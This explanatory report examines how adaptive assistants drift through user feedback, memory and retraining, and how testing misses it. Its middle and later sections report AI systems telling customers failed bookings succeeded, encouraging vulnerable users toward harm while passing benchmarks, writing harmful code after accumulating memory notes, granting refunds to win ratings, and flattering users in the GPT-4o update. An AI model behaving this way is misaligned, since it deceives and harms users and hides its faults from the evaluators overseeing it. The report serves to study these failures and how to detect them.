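# Monitoring an adaptive assistant for untested behaviour as it learns from users and meets new data

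## What is an adaptive assistant, and when is its behaviour untested?

An adaptive assistant is software that does tasks for people and changes its behaviour after release as it learns from them. Examples include spam filters, programs that recommend books, tools that categorise interview transcripts for a researcher, and chatbots with a memory. People want these changes because, for instance, a spam filter works better when it learns its owner's habits. But they make quality control difficult, because the assistant may have changed since it was last checked.

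The running example is a mail assistant that sorts incoming messages into folders and learns whenever its owner moves one. On Monday it files a supplier's invoice under "Newsletters", and the owner moves the invoice to "Accounts". By Friday the assistant sends everything from that supplier to "Accounts", which might include an invitation to a trade fair. Nobody has checked that last decision, and a check on Monday could not have caught it because the assistant would have filed the invitation differently then.

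Products of this kind have existed for years. Gmail's Priority Inbox ranks mail by how likely the recipient is to act on it. Google (2010) reported complaints that the feature learned too slowly, and said it had made it respond much more strongly to manual corrections.

### Three ways an assistant changes

The mail assistant in the example changes by retraining for one user. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, explain how this works at Google's scale. Each message has features $f_i$, such as the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. Two sets of weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output) act on those features. The weights $g_i$ belong to a global model trained on everyone's mail, and the weights $w_i$ belong to one user:

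$$s = \sum_i f_i g_i + \sum_i f_i w_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the user will act on the message within a set time. Suppose the global part of the score is −1. For a new user, $p \approx 0.27$. For a user whose past behaviour has pushed the personal part to +2, $s = 1$ and $p \approx 0.73$, so the same message may well fall on the other side of the threshold between important and unimportant. That threshold also differs between users, and it moves when a user keeps marking messages as important or keeps marking them as unimportant.

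A developer may instead retrain the assistant periodically on many users' feedback, so that one person's reactions change it for everyone else, including people who have never corrected it. The global weights in Priority Inbox change this way. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its coding model, Composer, much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into reward signals, and adjusts all the model's weights. Its engineers then run the new version against test suites, because it may be worse than its predecessor "in unexpected ways", and release it if they find no significant regression. User feedback also helped shape the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in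 2025.

Stored memory changes an assistant's outputs while the model's weights stay fixed. The assistant keeps notes from earlier sessions and adds the relevant ones to each new request, so the model responds to more text than the user typed. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that writes and revises such notes from past ChatGPT conversations. It also shows answers to the same questions with and without memory. When asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure under water, ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera, housing and lights and picks one trigger to buy.

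The three routes can run at once. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the sources of memory, and says that, under a separate setting, OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models for everyone. One conversation can therefore change the assistant for that user the same day and for other users some weeks later.

Memory probably deserves the most attention in assistants built on language models. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that the parameters of deployed models typically stay fixed, and describes an agent's state as four parts: model, memory, tools and workflow. The paper calls an agent "stateful" if it preserves such state across turns, "adaptive" if it updates the state from experience, and "self-evolving" if it makes those updates inside its own running loop. A model's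 version number identifies only one of the four parts, so assistants on the same version may behave quite differently for two users, or for one user in March and in June. An "update" here therefore means any change to a deployed assistant's weights, memory or instructions that can alter its outputs.

### Two sources of untested behaviour

An update can change the assistant's output for the same input. The supplier's trade-fair invitation, for example, would have gone to "Newsletters" on Monday but goes to "Accounts" on Friday. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) note in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* that an interactive system may label the same input differently from one week to the next, depending on what its user did in between.

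The inputs can also change while the assistant stays the same. If the owner moves to a legal department and starts to receive mail about patents, the assistant will sort it by rules that nobody has checked on patents. Researchers call this distribution shift, which means that the assistant receives different kinds of input from those it was trained or tested on. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that real chatbot prompts also differ significantly over time, between groups of users and across regions.

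In daily service, the assistant and its inputs can change at the same time, and a record of outputs alone does not separate the two. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' ratings of the same items in the weeks before the American midterm elections. After 25 days, a quarter of the presidential actions had drifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points, and by more than 1.15 points for Mistral, which had undergone a change of system. The study lists model updates, changed routing of requests, and shifts in public knowledge that chatbots pick up through web search as possible reasons. The last of these is a change of input, since the question is the same but the web pages are different. The order of the items also changed daily, and the measure compares individual runs, so it includes ordinary randomness. The figures therefore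 do not show how much of the drift came from changes in the models.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found a way to separate the effect of an agent's memory from the effect of changing data. They first ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over the period, but they also accumulated for a version without memory. Enron was heading for collapse and its mail was becoming more sensitive, so the rise was weak evidence about the effect of what the agent had stored.

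They then tested each memory design with the same 40 probes as its memory grew. They built the memory from the first few hundred interactions, put the probes to the assistant without letting it store them, added 200 more interactions, and asked again. Each probe also went to a twin with no memory. A failure counted only if the assistant with memory answered unsafely, the twin answered safely, and the unsafe content matched something in storage. On two synthetic office streams of about 4,000 interactions each, the failure rate climbed to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that keep notes for a long time and search them broadly. It mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that favours recent notes. Those rates apply to the chosen probes and don't estimate how often the assistant would fail on ordinary mail, but they show that answers to the same questions got worse even though the weights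 stayed the same.

### Test cases, tests, oracles and coverage

The vocabulary for this problem comes from software engineering. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011), in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, carried it over to assistants that learn, and built WYSIWYT/ML, the first tool for letting ordinary users test one. (The initials stand for "What You See Is What You Test", originally a method for spreadsheets, and machine learning.)

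A *test case* is an input together with the assistant's output for it, such as a message and the folder the assistant filed it in. A *test* is a judgement that the output is right or wrong, made by an *oracle*, a person or procedure that can decide this. If an assistant has filed ten thousand messages and no oracle has checked any of them, it has produced ten thousand test cases but no tests.

A test case includes the assistant's output, so if the assistant puts an old message in a different folder after an update, that is a new test case. The owner's earlier judgement does not settle whether the new folder is correct.

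No one can judge every message, so testers have to generalise from the ones they do judge. *Coverage* is the share of the assistant's current predictions for which earlier tests count as evidence, under a stated rule. In WYSIWYT/ML, the rule is that a test covers other messages that resemble the tested one and received the same label.

Groce and colleagues take a strict but understandable view of how much test evidence should carry over after an update. Their formal definitions treat a retrained classifier as a new program, with no assumed relationship between its tests and those of its predecessor. Suppose the owner approved the filing of an invoice in "Accounts" last week, and the new version files it there again. Her verdict on that invoice still stands, unless she has changed her mind. Extending her verdict to similar messages is doubtful, because it assumes that the assistant handles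 them for similar reasons, and retraining may have changed those reasons. Any coverage figure that includes messages no person has judged depends on that assumption.

### Why the developer is absent

Kulesza and colleagues describe how an adaptive assistant keeps changing after its developer has tested it. An expert writes the learning algorithm, trains a first version on initial examples, validates it and ships it. On the user's machine, the assistant then gathers new examples from the user's behaviour and generates new logic from them, which amounts to a new program. The expert is no longer there, so only the user is present to test it.

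Scale and privacy keep developers from inspecting what the assistant learns from each user, even when it runs on their own servers. Google updated millions of personal models a day for Priority Inbox, but Aberdeen and colleagues report that team members examined only the features and models of their own accounts for debugging and tuning. Periodic retraining is the exception, since Cursor's engineers can test each new shared version before release. However, they cannot test every combination of that version with a particular user's projects and habits.

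Being present wouldn't always help, because the developer may not know the right answer. A programmer can often check code by running it, but only the assistant's owner can say whether a message was worth interrupting her dinner. Google's Priority Inbox uses behaviour as a substitute for the user's judgement. It treats certain actions, such as opening or replying to a message soon after delivery, as signs that the message was important, and by that measure it was right about 80% of the time. But people open plenty of mail that they themselves call unimportant, so many of the decisions recorded as errors were correct from the user's point of view. Even complete logs of user behaviour would not have given Google a reliable way to tell which decisions were right.

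The people who can judge an assistant's behaviour are busy and usually not testers. Citing research on spreadsheets, Groce and colleagues suggest that end users may be willing to judge only a few cases, perhaps fewer than ten.

### Testing, active learning and debugging

An owner may use the same button to mark a message as misfiled when testing the assistant and when teaching it through active learning. The purpose of testing is to find out where the assistant fails. In active learning, the assistant tries to improve by asking the owner to label the examples that would teach it most. Groce and colleagues add that the user starts the process in testing, while the classifier starts it in active learning. Answering an active learner's questions can improve the assistant without giving the owner a clear idea of when to rely on it.

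*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) defines debugging as directly changing the assistant's logic. The paper's mail prototype let a user ask why a message would go to a certain folder, see how much each word counted towards that folder, and change those amounts.

Labelling messages is a slow way to repair an assistant. Participants in the WYSIWYT/ML study judged about 55 messages in ten minutes, and feeding their approvals back as training data raised accuracy by 3%. In another study using the same collection of newsgroup posts, participants spent ten minutes entering about 32 words and phrases that belong to a topic, which raised accuracy by 5%. The comparison across studies is rough, but it supports keeping testing and repair separate.

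Debugging still needs testing, first to find the fault and then to check the repair. In earlier experiments by the same research group, some users' corrections made the assistant's predictions worse. A repair is also an update, so it can create new untested behaviour.

### Untested does not mean wrong

The assistant in the WYSIWYT/ML study was already 85% accurate before any participant had judged a message. In a set of 200 messages, that makes 170 right answers and 30 wrong ones, all 200 untested. The error rate depends on the assistant, and one classifier that Groce and colleagues trained on 2,000 Reuters news stories failed on only 3.5% of randomly chosen cases.

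Changes in behaviour are often improvements. The global model alone misclassified 45% of 160,000 messages that Gmail users had marked by hand, and adding personal weights and thresholds cut the error rate to 31%. People mostly mark messages the system got wrong, so both rates overstate the errors in ordinary mail. Cursor reports that its retraining cut follow-up messages from dissatisfied users by about 3%.

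When the owner marks a message as misfiled and the assistant retrains, a similar message that used to go to the wrong folder may now go to the right one. Nobody has judged this new output, so by the definitions it is just as untested as a new mistake would be. A warning that behaviour is untested means that the owner's earlier judgements no longer cover it, and she has to check the output to learn whether it is right.

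## How does learning from users lead to behaviour nobody has tested?

When an owner corrects how the assistant handled one message, she usually wants it to apply the correction to similar messages too, so that she doesn't have to correct each one. The assistant's learning rule determines which messages count as similar, and these may include mail she never had in mind.

### A correction changes other decisions

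Suppose the mail assistant gives each word a weight, and marks a message as urgent if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. "Invoice" has a weight of 0.4, "overdue" −0.5 and "newsletter" −0.6. The message "invoice overdue" scores −0.1, so the assistant leaves it unmarked. The owner then marks it as urgent, and the assistant adds 0.3 to the weight of each word in that message.

| Message | Score before | Score after | Effect |
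|---|---|---|---|
| invoice overdue | −0.1 | 0.5 | becomes urgent, as the owner asked |
| invoice newsletter | −0.2 | 0.1 | becomes urgent, untested |
| overdue newsletter | −1.1 | −0.8 | stays unmarked |

The owner asked only for the first change, but the second came with it. If she tested the assistant last week and agreed that "invoice newsletter" could wait, that test no longer covers what the assistant does.

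With a rule this simple, a developer can calculate exactly which messages a correction will make urgent. If a message contains $m$ of the corrected words, its score rises by $0.3m$, so a message with an old score of $s$ becomes urgent if $-0.3m < s \le 0$. In other words, the correction changes messages that share words with the corrected one and were already close to the threshold. Language models don't have a list of word weights, so a developer has to measure leakage by comparing the outputs of the old and new versions. Leakage is the share of decisions outside an update's declared scope that the update changes.

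Training a language model on one task can change its behaviour on tasks that look unrelated. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had improved their programming by inventing coding tasks and solving them. The training involved no users and no explicitly harmful material, yet all the models became less safe on standard sets of harmful requests. A separate agent that operates a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites after training on its own failures.

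Learning from successful work can also make an assistant worse at other tasks. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a simulated customer-service agent only on conversations in which it had actually solved the customer's problem. It practised on airline and retail requests, but about three quarters of its successes involved airlines. After 30 days, the larger of two models solved 35% of the airline test tasks, up from 28%. On telecom problems, which it never practised, its success rate fell from 32% to 10%. The telecom score fell in all six runs, three for each model size. But the telecom test has only 40 tasks, and Kongsilp ran no comparison without learning, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

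### Users judge only what they see

Suppose the owner reads the messages marked as urgent and rarely opens the rest. She will notice when a newsletter is wrongly marked as urgent and correct the mark, which lowers the weights of the newsletter's words, but she won't notice an urgent message that the assistant left unmarked. All her corrections therefore lead the assistant to mark fewer messages as urgent, which leaves her less to complain about. Fewer corrections could mean that the assistant has improved, or that it misses more urgent mail.

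*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of this cycle. In the model, which goes back to Angluin (1988), a learner deploys a rule in each round, and users either accept it or return an input that it gets wrong. The feedback therefore depends on which rule the learner deployed. Users may also accept a rule that is good enough but not fully correct, so an end to complaints doesn't prove that the rule is correct.

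One of their examples shows that how quickly a system learns can depend heavily on which errors people report. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 messages matters, and the learner has to guess which one in each round. A wrong guess produces two errors, a false alarm on the guessed message and a miss on the real one. If users report only false alarms, as the owner who reads only mail marked urgent does, each complaint rules out a single message, and the learner may need 999 rounds. If they report one of the two errors at random, half of all complaints reveal the answer, so about two complaints are enough on average.

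Feedback carries even less information when users flag an error without giving the right answer. Braverman and colleagues compare feedback with and without the right answer, for users who report both types of error even-handedly. When users give the correct answer with each complaint, the number of rounds grows in proportion to $d$, a measure of how complex the possible rules are. When they don't, the upper limit on the number of rounds grows with $d \cdot k \log k$, where $k$ is the number of possible answers, and for some sets of rules no learner can do better. An owner who moves a message to the right folder gives the answer, but a chatbot user who taps a thumbs-down doesn't show which of a huge number of possible replies would have been right.

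Users may judge only a small share of a deployed chatbot's replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained models on the heart emojis that users of Meta AI can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The hearts cluster in a few uses, such as emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing, and people often add them at the end of a conversation.

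Meta's engineers trained a reward model, which scores replies, to predict these hearts. They labelled every reply without a heart as a negative example, even if the user was satisfied with it. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, and the engineers relied on a separate safety score to counteract the bias.

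Even a detailed comment may apply only under certain conditions. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user follows up by correcting a fact, setting a length limit, and asking for a kitchen analogy and an unrelated poem. The correction should probably change how the assistant answers that question for everyone. But if the assistant also learns to use kitchen analogies by default, it will use them with people who never asked for them.

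Their method, SLIFT, has a language model split each comment into parts and compare each part with the original task. Let $V(x)$ be the set of fully valid answers to task $x$, and $V(x;c)$ those that also satisfy part $c$ of the comment:

- If $V(x;c) = V(x)$, every valid answer has to satisfy the part. Li and colleagues call it a "Fix" and let it change the assistant's default behaviour.
- If $V(x;c)$ contains some of the valid answers but not all, the part is a "Spec", a wish that may apply only in some contexts.
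- Parts that are ambiguous, conflicting or unrelated are "Null", and the assistant learns nothing from them.

SLIFT trains one set of added weights on the Fix parts and a second set on the Spec parts. The second set learns when a draft answer needs further adjustment and when to leave it alone. Li and colleagues report strong results on two collections of feedback, one simulated and one from real chat logs, but these results don't show how the method would perform in a live service. The sorting also depends on how the model interprets the comment, so a passing wish misread as a requirement would still become a default.

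### Approval is an imperfect proxy

Developers who train on approval hope that people approve of what helps them. Approval is an unreliable sign of what helps users when they can't see the result, or when they enjoy hearing that they are right.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how badly learning from user feedback could go wrong, using language models to play the users. The assistant, a small model with safety training called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to the simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. A second model rated the replies as a user might.

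In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current assistant and selected those with the highest and lowest ratings. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each example. The new version then held the next round of conversations. A company might retrain a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in much the same way.

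Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the assistant's tool returned an error that the customer could not see. Customers tended to react badly when told about an error, and the assistant began telling them that the booking had succeeded, or questioning whether they should make the trip at all. In the therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or become violent, because those simulated users rewarded encouragement.

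Real users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share who did. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the others described independent people. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give the rest normal advice. A tester who posed as 50 randomly chosen users would have had a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

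Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. On tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, scores often stayed the same even when all users had rewarded harmful replies. In the 2% experiment, the trained model's scores matched those of the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores. In the booking setting, using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

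The experiment shows that approval training can produce targeted harm without an attacker, but it can't establish how often this happens in real products. The ratings came from a model following instructions, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The assistants were also small by current standards, although the researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

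Later work provides evidence from real users. Besides the withdrawn GPT-4o update, Meta's experiment with hearts is useful because Han and colleagues compared three versions of the model in live service, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The versions differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted in training, relative to scores for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
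|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In Meta's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people tend to add hearts when a conversation ends. The model learned to say goodbye as well as to be friendly. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user whose message it could not interpret. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

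Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise amounts to only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. Goodbyes rose by about 2,100 over the same number of replies. The reward model predicted hearts well, and its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts those versions received. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a high score was little evidence that a reply was true.

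The side effects at Meta were much milder than those in the simulation, but approval can accompany more serious problems in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. A language model looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs or values, or lead to actions that don't fit those values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The most common cause was the assistant agreeing too readily with what the user already believed.

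According to *Who's in Charge?*, conversations with disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This suggests that training on those ratings without other checks could make the behaviour more common, although it does not show that training on ratings caused the behaviour.

Ratings may also come too early. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it immediately. A thumbs-up on the draft would have recorded their satisfaction before they knew the outcome.

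### Repeated learning can degrade a model

When an assistant retrains every night, a small error in choosing training examples can grow, because each version produces the examples for the next. Kongsilp followed this process through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, using two small Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the smaller model attempted 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight training adjusted a small set of added weights. In the morning the model took an exam of 50 fixed tasks, scored from 0 to 100, that it never trained on. The first experiment compared five arrangements, with these average scores after two weeks:

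| What decided which attempts to learn from | Exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no learning) | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves had scored much better halfway through. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's comments and 45 with them, while models that learned from the true outcome averaged 62. A developer who tested the self-judging models after a week might well have approved them for release, but a week later all nine had dropped below their day-7 scores.

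More time did not help the five models that judged themselves after hearing the user. In a year-long version, they were back at their starting level by day 14 and ended the year with an average score of 5. The one model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after its early rise. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the added weights, some meant to protect earlier learning, and scores declined under all four.

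An assistant can learn from users' reactions instead of judging itself, but only if it interprets them correctly. Kongsilp built a separate model to interpret reactions and kept it fixed, so that the assistant's learning could not change how reactions were scored. An early version scored politeness as success. When the assistant failed to buy a pair of loafers, the user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the model gave this its top score. Three of five assistants learned from one to three such failures on their first night, and their exam scores fell to 3 or below the next day and never recovered.

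The next version of the interpreter first checked whether a reaction clearly judged the result. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. With this version, four of five assistants scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores of assistants that learned from true outcomes. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though no more than a tenth of their lessons came from failed attempts. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from only about two attempts a day. Kongsilp doubts that this alone explains the decline, because assistants in an earlier experiment had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks.

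An interpreter cannot learn from a user's reaction what the user doesn't know. Kongsilp's customer-service experiment used $\tau^2$-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database that records what the agent did. Customers sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed, for example when it did not complete a request to cancel all their flights. The interpreter read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

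Across 97 of the two-week WebShop lives, assistants with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 assistants that learned from interpreted reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned anything.

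These results come from very small models and simulated users, and a larger model may judge its own work better. The skill was also unusually simple. The models mostly learned to complete a purchase in WebShop, and a "collapsed" model had almost entirely stopped buying. The self-judging models also received second attempts and an extra kind of training that the models learning from true outcomes did not, which may explain part of the gap. A company that tests each version before release, as Cursor does, could catch a sudden collapse, but an assistant that retrains overnight on its owner's phone may have no such check.

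### Memory can shift behaviour without retraining

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that a growing memory alone made unsafe answers more common in simulated office streams. Shao and colleagues call unintended changes of this kind "misevolution". Their memory experiments, also simulations, show that even notes about successful work can weaken an agent's safeguards.

In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes came from ordinary programming work, without any user feedback.

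In a second experiment, which added feedback, the researchers wrote 40 case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed past actions and how people had responded to them, followed by a new request. In a medical example, reassurance and breathing exercises had earned good feedback before, and the agent recommended them again to a user who had been shot. Across seven leading models of 2025, agents acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8% of cases on average when given these histories, and in none without them. The researchers designed the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 71.8% measures how susceptible the models are, and real memories may contain such shortcuts much less often.

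Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the unsafe share in the case histories from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its starting level.

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated users, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

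The exact round means little because the result comes from a single simulation with ten test requests, but how abruptly the behaviour changed matters for planning tests. When the same researchers tracked models that retrained their own weights over 200 steps, safety declined gradually, so periodic tests could show the trend. The customer-service agent's change at round 50 came without such warning, and one well-rated mistake was enough to alter how it handled later requests.

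## What happened when deployed assistants were updated from user feedback?

Two companies have published accounts of training a live product on its users' reactions. OpenAI wrote its account after an update to ChatGPT went wrong, and Cursor wrote one to explain how it improves its coding tools. Most of the detail comes from the companies, and outsiders can't check much of it.

### How the GPT-4o update came about

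On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

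OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model and reviewed it. OpenAI first trained the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generated its own answers, OpenAI scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

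The score combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used fresher training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

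An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this in combination. Suppose the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Score on the main signal | Score on user approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If approval has a share $\lambda$ of the total weight, the candid answer scores $0.7 - 0.3\lambda$ and the flattering one $0.5 + 0.4\lambda$. The flattering answer scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. One change that moves 15% of the total weight to approval leaves the candid answer ahead, but a second brings $\lambda$ to 0.30, and training starts to favour flattery.

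OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Neither of its statements describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It's also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's article of the same name, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs data this way before. But in its first statement, OpenAI mentions such ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models.

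### Why four kinds of review missed it

OpenAI reviewed the combined model in four ways. One was an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Review | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on prepared sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
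| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style.

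OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a vague sense that something was wrong. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The offline evaluations failed because their coverage was too narrow. They tested some kinds of answers, such as solutions to maths problems, but provided little evidence about how the model would respond to someone who wanted support for a rash decision. Good average results across the tested categories could not make up for that, however many prompts each category contained.

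The A/B test included ordinary conversations and could have closed the gap with a suitable measure, but it measured approval, which the update had trained the model to increase. In the invented example, flattery scores 0.9 on approval and candour scores 0.4, so an A/B test would favour the flattering model however much harm it did. Adding participants would have made the result more precise but still misleading.

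Ratings of single replies may also miss effects that build up. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user who likes one compliment may find the twentieth irritating, or may make a bad decision after a week of constant agreement.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. He seems right in this case, because the testers' impressions were the only evidence of a problem. But OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If that happens often, giving testers a veto would block many good updates. When testers feel uneasy, a developer could instead collect the replies that felt wrong and test whether the new version produces more of them.

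### From release to rollback

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Its *Model Release Notes* for that day announced better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. They did not mention the new reward signal.

By Saturday the problem was public. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

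The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which suggests that some of the problem was older than the version OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version it restored. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing sycophancy would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

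Restoring old weights also leaves some effects of an update in place. Users may already have acted on bad advice. The April update had changed when ChatGPT saved memories, and the memories it saved that weekend could have influenced the restored model's later answers. OpenAI didn't say in either of its two accounts whether it reviewed those memories.

### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches over problems with personality or other behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, let users choose between personalities, and publish more informative release notes that included known limitations. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

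The clearest evidence that OpenAI followed through came three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, while GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

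These are large improvements, and the measurements on real traffic make them more convincing. But OpenAI had again trained a model on a score and then evaluated it for the quality that the score measured. If the training score and the evaluations rely on similar judgements, both could miss subtler flattery. The system card does not explain how much they differ.

OpenAI pays more attention in its later reports to the harm that sycophancy can cause. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it introduced tests for emotional reliance, among others. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user talks to the model over many turns, which gives problems time to develop. OpenAI also looked for unsafe replies during its online experiments with that model. This addresses one weakness of the April 2025 review, because an online experiment can now produce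 evidence against a model even if users like it.

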